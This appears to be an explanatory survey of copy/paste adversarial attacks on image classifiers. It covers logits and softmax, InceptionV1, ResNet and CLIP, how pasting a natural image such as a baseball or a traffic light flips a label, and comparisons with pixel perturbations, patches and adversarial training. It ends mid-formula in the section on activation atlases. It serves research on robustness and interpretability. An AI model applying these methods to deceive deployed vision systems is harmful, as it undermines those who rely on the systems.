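# Copy/paste attacks on image classifiers: how pasting one natural image into another causes errors, and what the errors reveal

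## How an image classifier turns a picture into a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "grey whale" or "frying pan". In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues tested a classifier that had won the field's main competition in 2014. When they pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's label changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Researchers call this a copy/paste attack.

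The mistake is easier to understand if you know some of the arithmetic that turns pixels into a label. Most of it is too long to follow by hand, but the last steps are short.

### From pixels to an embedding

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. The classifier in the whale example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed it for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014), so its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

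InceptionV1 is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a unit takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies the unit with the same weights at every position in that layer. Each unit therefore produces a map of activations, which are high where the picture contains what the unit responds to and zero or close to it elsewhere.

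Training sets these weights using labelled photographs. After each batch, it shifts the weights slightly so that the correct labels would have scored higher. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks this way on 1.28 million photographs, in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 batches. Only the labels guide training, and they don't indicate which part of a photograph shows the whale, so the units come to respond to whatever helped to get the labels right.

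Carter and colleagues found that the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and simple patterns, the middle layers to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the final layers to content closer to a single class. In their example, middle-layer activations for windows, cranes and water all contribute to the label "fireboat". The window activations on their own contribute more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat".

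The grid gets coarser and the number of units grows from the early layers to the later ones. InceptionV1 has 64 units on a 112 by 112 grid after its first layer, and 1,024 units on a 7 by 7 grid just before average pooling. Average pooling replaces each unit's 49 activations with their mean. The 1,024 means form the picture's embedding, and the network computes the label from this embedding alone.

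Averaging discards position, so an object in a corner of the picture counts for roughly as much as the same object in the middle. The two aren't exactly equal because late units draw on a wide area and a new object can also alter the activations around it. Averaging also reduces the influence of small objects. If a unit is active at only four of the 49 positions and zero elsewhere, its activation must average 12.25 at those four to bring the overall mean up to 1.

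### From the embedding to a label

The last layer gives every class a raw score, its logit, by a weighted sum over the embedding:

logit(c) = w(c,1) × a(1) + w(c,2) × a(2) + … + w(c,K) × a(K)

Here a(k) is the mean activation of unit k, w(c,k) is the weight connecting unit k to class c, and K is the number of units. With 1,024 units and 1,000 classes, InceptionV1 has about a million of these weights. Many networks also add a constant for each class. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set these constants to zero and reported little or no effect on classification.

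A function called the softmax then turns the logits into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

confidence(c) = exp(logit(c)) / (sum of exp(logit(j)) over all classes j)

The class with the highest confidence becomes the label. For example, a hypothetical network could have three classes and three units that respond to grey skin, open water and teeth. A photograph of a whale might give those units mean activations of 2, 1 and 0.

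| | Grey skin | Open water | Teeth | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | | |
| Weights for "grey whale" | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Weights for "great white shark" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| Weights for "sandbar" | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The logit for "grey whale" is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 4. The exponentials of the three logits are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1.6, which add up to 76.3. Dividing 54.6 by 76.3 gives the confidence of 0.72.

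Now suppose that something added to the picture raises the third activation from 0 to 1 without changing the activations for grey skin and water. The logits become 3.5, 5.0 and 0.5, and the confidences become 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, so the label is now "great white shark". A smaller rise, to 0.3, would leave the label at "grey whale" but increase the confidence in "great white shark" from 0.26 to 0.43. Studies of attacks often report confidences as well as labels because the label alone doesn't show these smaller changes.

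The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. If one class's logit is one point higher than another's, its confidence is about 2.7 times as high. The confidences add up to 1 for any input, including a picture that shows none of the listed classes or several of them. A confidence of 0.97 therefore measures how one class compares with the others on the list, and is a poor guide to how likely the label is to be right on an unusual picture.

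Since averaging and the last layer are both linear, one can also weight the activations at each position first and average them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues used this to draw what they called a class activation map, which shows how much each region of a picture adds to the logit of a class. In one photograph of a domed building, the round upper part contributed to "dome" and the flat lower part to "palace". A logit is in this sense a sum of contributions from different parts of the picture, and nothing in the formula checks whether those parts belong to one object.

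### The label sets and the networks

The 1,000 classes of InceptionV1 come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly competition chose the classes from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into a hierarchy. They chose them so that no class contains another. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. Each has exactly one correct label, even if it also shows other things.

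The choice of classes is peculiar. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they include 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog are separate classes, though few people could tell them apart. Many of the photographs do include people, and Carter and colleagues found that InceptionV1's activations for people contribute to labels for things people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "hammer".

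Some copy/paste experiments use another label set, Places365. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with 365 scene categories and 1,803,460 training photographs, between 3,068 and 5,000 per category. ImageNet treats an elevator as an object, while the Places database has separate categories for an elevator's door, interior and lobby. The objects in a scene are usually only evidence for its label. The borders between scenes can also be vague, since a field shades into a forest, and human annotators confused "pond" with "lake".

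Besides InceptionV1, the most important networks here are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which He and colleagues introduced in 2015. The number in each name is the number of layers with weights. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to its own input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Like InceptionV1, both networks end with average pooling, a linear layer and a softmax, but their embeddings have 512 and 2,048 entries respectively. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) studies a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and uses the weight between a unit and a class to measure how much the unit contributes to that class.

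These three networks are historical test cases. *MAPS* (2026) reports that GoogLeNet correctly labels 69.78% of ImageNet validation photographs and ResNet-18 69.76%, compared with 84.06% for ConvNeXt-Base, a later convolutional network. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a large pretrained network with a linear classifier on top reaches 89.3%.

The models that classify images in 2026 fall into a few families, which *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares:

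- supervised networks, trained on labelled pictures as the older ones were;
- self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels (an encoder is a network whose product is an embedding);
- encoders trained on pictures together with their captions, such as CLIP;
- the encoders inside multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and can answer a question about a picture in words.

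The families overlap in their uses. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests many encoders as the visual part of a language model, including DINOv3, which is self-supervised, and MetaCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP.

Many classifiers built on newer networks still apply a linear layer to an embedding, so the arithmetic above applies to them too. To measure what a multimodal model has learned about ImageNet's classes, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) freezes the model, averages its final activations over the picture and fits a linear classifier to 50 training photographs per class. *FOCUS* (2026) does much the same for photographs of the retina, but takes the embedding from a single summary position instead of an average. A current model may not make the same mistakes as a ResNet-18, because its weights and training photographs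 are different, and only testing the newer model can show whether it does.

### CLIP: classification without a fixed list

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. It has no last layer with a weight for every class. Training takes a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions, computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, and adjusts both encoders to make each picture most similar to its own caption. Each batch is in effect a classification task in which every caption is a class with one example.

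To classify a picture, a user writes down any list of class names. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, set out the rule. CLIP puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", computes the embedding of that sentence, and compares it with the embedding of the picture by their cosine similarity:

similarity(image, text) = (image embedding · text embedding) / (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

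The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and CLIP's label is the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. To get confidences, CLIP divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, and applies the softmax. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.28 for "grey whale" and 0.25 for "great white shark" become logits of 28 and 25, and this difference of 3 makes the confidence for "grey whale" about 20 times that for "great white shark".

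Once the embeddings have length 1, the similarity is a weighted sum over the image embedding, the same formula as for InceptionV1, except that the text encoder computes the weights from the words of the class name. Adding a class takes one more sentence and no training, but CLIP can still only pick the best match among the names supplied.

The version of CLIP that Gandelsman and colleagues studied uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, which cuts the picture into square patches and lets information pass between all of them. It reads its output from one extra position, the class token, whereas the older networks average over the grid. It also has units, each with an activation at every patch.

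### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or selected so that a model gives a wrong answer, with human judgement as the usual standard for what is wrong. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) count an attack on a classifier as successful if the network's answer differs from that of an oracle, such as a person. The definition allows large, visible changes, although the best-known adversarial examples are photographs with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

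An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The source class is the original picture's class, and the target class is the wrong class the attacker aims for. In one test by Casper and colleagues, the source class was "bee" and the target class was "fly". The network was initially 55% confident in "bee", but after the researchers pasted a traffic light into the picture, it was 97% confident in "fly". The label "traffic light" would hardly have been an error, since the picture now contained one.

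An attack that works on one photograph may not work on others. In a class-universal attack, the same pasted image works on many pictures of the source class. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, tested candidates for such attacks by pasting each one at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class. Some earlier copy/paste attacks used only one source photograph each, so they are weaker evidence about how a network treats the whole class.

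Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the network. An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights and activations and calculate how any change to the input would alter the logits. An attacker with black-box access can only submit pictures and observe the answers, or design an attack on other networks and hope it also works on this one.

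## What a copy/paste attack is, and how it differs from small pixel changes

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another and causes a misclassification that a person would not expect. Casper and colleagues give this definition in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They add that copy/paste attacks are more restricted than patch attacks, because the inserted content has to be a natural object. The definition contains five separate conditions:

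1. The inserted image is natural, meaning an ordinary photograph or a piece cut from one.
2. Nobody has optimized its pixels against a classifier.
3. It does not show the target class.
4. The subject of the original photograph stays visible.
5. The new label surprises a person who looks at the result.

In symbols, the attacker takes a photograph x, a second photograph p and a mask m, which is 1 inside the pasted region and 0 elsewhere, and produces

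x′ = m × p + (1 − m) × x

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses the photograph p and the size and position of the region, and nothing else. The traffic light that made a ResNet-50 report "fly" for a picture of a bee meets all five conditions. Other cases are harder to place.

### Hard cases

A photograph can contain a pattern made by an optimizer. Casper and colleagues printed ten patches that they had optimized against a ResNet-50 and photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 0.312 on these photographs. If someone cropped out one of these patches and pasted it into another picture, the inserted image would be a photograph of a real, printed object, but the error would still depend on the optimized pattern. The definition therefore needs both conditions.

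Choosing a photograph is a mild form of optimization. In the follow-up study, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper and colleagues searched 265,457 candidate pictures. Choosing one of them takes about 18 bits of information, whereas an optimizer can freely adjust all 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits in the pixels of a 64 by 64 patch. Selection therefore offers far fewer ways to find a meaningless pattern that happens to suit one network, although it can still favour photographs with odd details.

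The third condition, that the pasted picture must not show the target class, would be better if it also excluded anything that closely resembles the target. ImageNet has separate classes for African and Indian elephants. One attack in the follow-up study aimed to make a classifier label photographs of hippopotamuses "Indian elephant", and the search returned pictures of African elephants, which a filter for the target class had missed. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure. The pasted pictures meet the third condition as worded, but the attack fails the fifth because nobody is surprised when an elephant in the picture leads to an elephant label.

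How much a pasted picture resembles the target class depends partly on what the viewer has been told. One optimized patch in the 2021 study looked like a crane to the researchers, and the network classified it as one, but its colours and patterning also suggested a pufferfish, the target class. Casper and colleagues point out that the target's features are much easier to see once you know what the target is. A fair check would show the pasted picture to people who don't know the target class.

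Pasting a picture of the target class into a photograph often fails to change the label to that class, so a success with a picture of something unrelated needs explaining. When Casper and colleagues shrank photographs of randomly chosen target classes and used them as patches, the ResNet-50's mean confidence in the target was 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for a network that spread its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. The follow-up study used larger patches, pairs of similar classes and a selection of the best candidates. In that study, 10.4% of patches cut from target-class pictures succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, compared with 6.9% of the patches selected by its search for copy/paste attacks.

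Pasting also hides part of the original photograph. If a baseball covers a whale's head, the label may change because the evidence for "grey whale" is hidden, not because the baseball added evidence for "great white shark". If the patch hides the whole subject, the picture no longer belongs to the source class. Random placement makes this uncommon. A 100 by 100 patch fits into a 256 by 256 picture at 157 × 157 = 24,649 positions, and it completely covers a 60 by 60 object in the centre at 41 × 41 = 1,681 of them, or 7%. Complete covering therefore cannot explain an attack that works at most positions. Partial covering is more common, and pasting a plain grey square in the same places would show how much of the effect it explains.

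After a paste, the picture shows two things, and its correct label is no longer obvious. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, argue that a picture showing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, and they recommend benchmarks that allow for several objects or labels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, raise the more basic problem that an edited picture is probably not a photograph of any real scene, so its true class is hard to determine. They keep the unedited picture's label because they assume their small perturbations can't change the true class. We can't assume the same of a patch that covers a seventh of the picture.

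A workable solution is to count a label as an error only if a person would not accept it. For the whale with the baseball, "grey whale" and "baseball" are both acceptable, but "great white shark" is not. Under this rule, the reverse of the bee attack, in which Casper and colleagues pasted bees into photographs of traffic lights and aimed for the label "fly", is a doubtful case. They do not claim that the results are necessarily adversarial. At worst, the network mistook a bee for a fly.

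Surprise depends on what a person already knows. Someone who has studied a network may well predict that pasting in the baseball will make it answer "shark", and making such predictions is the purpose of studying it. The surprise condition therefore has to refer to a person who knows the list of classes but nothing about the network. Elsayed and colleagues insist that an adversarial example causes a mistake, which is not the same as a departure from human judgement. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what people answer. The two standards agree for most objects, because the class names are everyday words. But if a person can't tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog, their surprise is weak evidence that the network has confused the two.

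Researchers learn nothing from some attacks that meet all five conditions. In one attack, meant to change the classifier's label from "damselfly" to "dragonfly", the successful pictures had no visible similarity to each other. In another, from "redbone" to "vizsla" (two breeds of dog), the successful pictures formed a coherent set, but brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass all recurred, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. A person can usually describe a copy/paste error, but researchers have to check that this is true for each attack.

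### How large the changes are

For the invisible changes that most research on adversarial examples deals with, the attacker looks for a list of pixel changes d such that

size of d ≤ ε, and the label of x + d is wrong

where ε is a small fixed limit. A norm measures the size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that stays under such a limit is a norm-bounded perturbation.

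With white-box access, the search takes only a few lines of code. Elsayed and colleagues calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the confidence in the target class, move all the values a small step in that direction, and pull back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value. They repeat this many times. In a well-known example, a perturbation of this general type changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Each value moved by less than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a standard 8-bit image file to record.

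Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many of them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Under an L∞ limit of ε, a perturbation can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if a linear model had 150,528 inputs and weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, the absolute weights would sum to about 1,505. A limit of 4/255 would then allow a shift of 23.6, enough to overturn almost any lead between two logits. Deep networks are not linear in their pixels, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

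A pasted picture makes a much larger change to a much smaller area. The follow-up study by Casper and colleagues pasted patches of 100 by 100 pixels into pictures of 256 by 256. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, pasting in part of an unrelated photograph could plausibly change each value in the patch by 0.3, while the usual limit for norm-bounded perturbations on ImageNet is 4/255, or about 0.016, for every value in the picture.

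| | Pasted patch | Perturbation at the limit of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 10,000 of 65,536 (15.3%) | up to all 65,536 |
| Largest change to one value (L∞) | 0.3 | 0.016 |
| Total change (L2) | √(30,000 × 0.3²) ≈ 52 | √196,608 × 4/255 ≈ 7 |

The patch exceeds the L∞ limit by a factor of 19 and the L2 limit by a factor of about seven. But an L2 limit does not always rule out pasting. Diehl and colleagues used pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and accepted any change with an L2 norm below 25.89. A pasted square of roughly 50 by 50 pixels, again with changes of 0.3, would fall below that threshold, and some of their own pasted pictures did. The L∞ limit, however, excludes every paste unless the new content almost matches what it replaces.

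### Related kinds of error

The broadest category is the unrestricted adversarial example, which Casper and colleagues take from 2018 work by Song and colleagues. It includes copy/paste attacks because it sets no limit on how much an image can change. Without that limit, someone has to act as the oracle and judge what each picture shows.

| | What enters the picture | Optimized? | Can a person describe it? |
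|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/paste attack | a photograph of something else | no, only selected | usually |
| Norm-bounded perturbation | tiny changes to many pixels | yes | no |
| Adversarial patch | a visible patch | yes | seldom |
| Generated "natural" example | a whole new picture | yes, through a generator | often |
| Unmodified photograph | nothing | no | often, but the cause is unclear |

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. They insert it with the formula above, but an optimizer sets the pixels of p. The optimizer lowers the classifier's average error, measured against the target class, over many source photographs, positions and distortions such as rotation and blur, so the patch has to work almost anywhere. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also optimizes the mask m, with separate penalties that keep the patch small and its pattern smooth.

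Optimized patches are visible but often hard to interpret. When Casper and colleagues optimized pixels directly to make a network classify bees as flies, they got a fine-grained pattern with no coherent objects in it. The pattern exposed a weakness in the network but didn't explain it. A patch made by optimizing inside an image generator contained coloured circles, which gave them the idea of trying a traffic light. They still could not be sure that the circles had caused the error, since an optimized patch may also contain patterns that nobody notices. Pasting in a photo of a real traffic light removes any such patterns the optimizer might have added.

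The best-known patch makes classifiers report "toaster", and Elsayed and colleagues observe that parts of it look like a toaster to people. It may therefore be closer to an exaggerated picture of a toaster than to a misleading picture of something else. Patches remain effective against many classifiers. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they cut the accuracy of two older convolutional networks, ResNet-18 from 76.08% to 29.78% and VGG-16 from 78.30% to 46.45%. Attention-based networks were more robust. These figures measure how much harm a small region can do when an attacker controls every pixel in it, not how often ordinary objects cause errors.

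Some photographs fool classifiers without any editing. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 of them in a dataset called ImageNet-A, keeping only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Radford and colleagues reported in their paper on CLIP that a ResNet-101 labelled 2.7% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 77.1% for the best CLIP model. The two models were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

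A collection like ImageNet-A shows that a network fails on real scenes, which a pasted composite can't show, but it is less useful for finding out why. An ImageNet-A photograph may have an unusual background, an odd angle and a distracting object all at once, with no second version in which only one of these is changed. In a copy/paste attack, the altered photograph can be compared with the original. Casper and colleagues also point out that a fixed set of photographs can't reveal a harmful combination of objects that isn't in the set. And because the ImageNet-A photographs were chosen for being misclassified by a ResNet-50, a newer model could score well on them and still fail on photographs chosen the same way against it.

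**Generated "natural" examples** come from an image generator, a network trained to produce pictures that resemble photographs. An attacker searches the generator's inputs for a picture that fools a classifier but still shows something object-like. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with a generator called BigGAN. They described each picture by 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled its details and two set the mixture of two classes. An evolutionary search adjusted these numbers until one classifier was confident of the first class and a second classifier was confident of the other. Some of the resulting pictures are easy to recognise and others are ambiguous, so "natural" describes them only loosely. They can show exactly where two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, draw the line between "lion" and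 "race car". They don't isolate one object as the cause, because the whole picture changes during the search.

The 2019 "copy and paste" method of Diehl and colleagues has a similar name but a different purpose. Their attacker sees only the network's label and tries to make it output a chosen class with a small change to the image, measured by L2 distance. The usual search starts from a full picture of the target class and moves gradually towards the original, which takes thousands of queries. Their search starts instead from the original photograph with the most telling piece of a target-class picture pasted in, for instance a lion's face over a water bottle. They generate 50 such composites, try those closest to the original first, and take the first that the network labels as the target. The search then shrinks the change until it is practically invisible. With some retuning, this reduced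 the median number of queries against an Inception-v3 from 5,485 to 1,028. The pasted piece deliberately shows the target class, so the method gives no information about unexpected associations.

### What small perturbations exploit

An influential account of norm-bounded perturbations makes them look more like copy/paste attacks than one would expect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. Only the labels guide training, so an invisible pattern that separates cats from dogs is as useful to a classifier as a tail or a pair of ears. On this account, a perturbation works by altering such patterns.

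They define this precisely for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every picture.
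- A useful feature is non-robust if it does not survive this test.

For example, if y × f(x) averages 0.4 and an allowed perturbation can lower it by 1, the attacker can bring the average down to −0.6, so the feature then counts as evidence for the wrong class.

To show that classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they changed a picture of a dog slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for a cat, then labelled the picture "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing about real cats.

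| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The most striking result is in the bottom row, where the labels followed a fixed rule. For example, all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "bird". A classifier that learned from visible content would call a real cat a bird, so its accuracy on the test pictures should fall below 10%. The actual classifier reached 43.7%, so the invisible patterns must have outweighed the visible ones.

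The experiment drew criticism, some of which Ilyas and colleagues report themselves. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the set with random labels, because a perturbation towards "cat" also makes a picture's robust features very slightly more cat-like. This leakage accounts for only a small amount of accuracy, and it is a weaker objection to the set with the fixed rule, where most of the visible content is misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others and can't be used to train a good classifier, so some adversarial examples are just defects of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their results don't exclude other causes. But they maintain that useful non-robust features exist, and that classifiers will stay vulnerable as long as training doesn't discourage the use of these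 features.

A rival explanation for adversarial examples is superposition. A layer with 512 units may represent far more than 512 features, which it can only do by storing them in overlapping combinations of units. If 100 other features each overlap by 0.1 with the combination for teeth, a perturbation that changes each of them by 0.05 shifts the reading for teeth by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each of those features changes only slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, but drew no firm conclusion about how much of the problem this explains in real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further, arguing that superposition may be the main cause. They show that controlling superposition in small networks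 changes how robust they are, and that training a ResNet-18 to be robust reduces its superposition. They also say that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

The two explanations may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a network trained to resist perturbations drops its non-robust features, so it can store the rest with less overlap. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

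The main lesson from Ilyas and colleagues for copy/paste attacks is that the visible features of a pasted picture may not be what causes the error. A person can name what the picture adds, such as coloured lights in a row or the stitching on a baseball, and can find another object that has it, which nobody can do with a norm-bounded perturbation. But every photograph also contains patterns that people can't see. If pasting in one photograph of a traffic light changes a classifier's label from bee to fly, the cause may be the visible lights or an invisible pattern in that photograph. If many different photographs of traffic lights have the same effect, the visible lights are much more likely to be the cause.

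### Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over

The standard defence against norm-bounded perturbations is adversarial training. For each training picture, a search finds the allowed perturbation that raises the error most, and training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on these perturbed pictures. This has made ImageNet models more robust, but they label unmodified pictures less accurately than the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 30 ImageNet models listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, under the limit of 4/255. On average they label 73.12% of unmodified pictures correctly and 46.69% under attack. The most robust one, a transformer, reaches 78.80% and 62.12%. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison gets 91.0% on unmodified pictures. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

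A pasted patch changes the image far more than this limit allows, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to it. The training could still help indirectly, if making a network rely less on invisible patterns also makes it recognize objects more as people do.

In one test, training on visible attacks protected a network against the same attacks. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues took five pairs of similar classes, such as great white shark and grey whale. For each pair they generated 1,024 pictures, half of them with an adversarial change made through an image generator. They then trained a network on these pictures to tell the two classes apart. The unchanged half kept the network from using the presence of a patch as a clue.

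| Pair of classes | Gain in accuracy, patch attacks | Mean gain, three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Great white shark / grey whale | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Alligator / crocodile | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Lion / tiger | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Frying pan / wok | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Scuba diver / snorkel | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The average gain over all pairs and kinds of attack was 42 percentage points. A gain of 69 points is possible only if the network started at 31% accuracy or lower, which is worse than chance, so the attacks had been very effective before the training. But each network was tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether training on invisible perturbations helps against visible ones, or whether training on generated patches helps against pasted photographs.

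Training a network to resist small pixel changes can make it depend more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on composite pictures, in which an object appears over a background from another photograph. This is close to a copy/paste attack, except that the new content surrounds the subject. They compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random ones. A larger difference means the network depends more on the background, a spurious feature that often accompanies the class without being part of it. The difference was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against L2 perturbations and five of the ten trained against L∞ perturbations. For a ResNet-50 trained with a large L2 limit, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

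They explain this by the limit on how much an attacker can change the image. The attacker can put the whole change into the object if the classifier uses only the object, but has to divide it if the classifier also uses the background, which makes the classifier harder to fool. This argument works for the L2 norm. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker doesn't have to divide the change, and the effect appears in their linear model only when the spurious feature is on a larger scale than the others. In another experiment, they slightly raised the red values in pictures of five CIFAR-10 classes and the green values in the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the trained networks withstood perturbations. Adversarial training can therefore make a network more dependent on the kind of association that a pasted picture exploits. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations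 on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding to the same effect.

Reznik and colleagues tested more generally whether robust networks classify images as people do. Using four classifiers with strong adversarial training, they generated 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two of the classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures made against a particular classifier, its label matched a given person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures for which all ten viewers chose the same label. The design did not force this result, since a simulation showed that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%.

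They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models that best resisted small perturbations did not agree with people more than the others did. Robust networks share something with human vision, but an attacker who targets one of them can find many pictures on which it disagrees with people. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which fixes the label only in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph and gives no direct guidance about pictures further away.

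*Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Accuracy fell below random guessing when they counted only the worst result across all the attacks.

None of these experiments compares how often class-universal copy/paste attacks succeed against an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, though the test would be easy to run. An adversarially trained network depends less on patterns that people can't see, so a larger share of its remaining errors should come from content that a person could name. It may make fewer copy/paste errors than an ordinary network, or it may make just as many but ones that are easier to describe.

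## Attacks designed by reading a network's internal units

Carter and colleagues chose the baseball after looking at the kinds of image content that count as evidence for "great white shark" in InceptionV1. They noticed something that resembled a baseball, then pasted a baseball into a photograph of a whale. Two later studies also examined a network before choosing what to paste, starting from descriptions of single units.

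### The activation atlas

Single units can be hard to interpret because a network mostly uses them in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore works with activation vectors, each of which lists the activations of all the units in a layer at one position of the grid. An activation atlas is a map of the vectors that occur in practice.

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. Record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In a middle layer a vector may have 512 entries.
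2. Project the vectors onto a plane with a program such as UMAP or t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average all the vectors that fall into the same cell.
4. Draw a picture for each cell by feature visualization. An optimizer adjusts the pixels of an image until the network's activations for it resemble the cell's average vector.
5. Calculate which classes the activations in each cell support.

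In the fourth step, the optimizer maximizes (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ, where v is the average vector, h is the activation vector that the image produces, and cos is their cosine similarity. The second factor favors images that activate the units in proportions similar to those in v, not just images that activate some of them strongly. The optimized pictures only give a person ideas for the attack, which uses an ordinary picture.

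The fifth step uses a quantity called attribution:

attribution(c) = h(1) × g(c,1) + h(2) × g(c,2) + … + h(K) × g(c,K)

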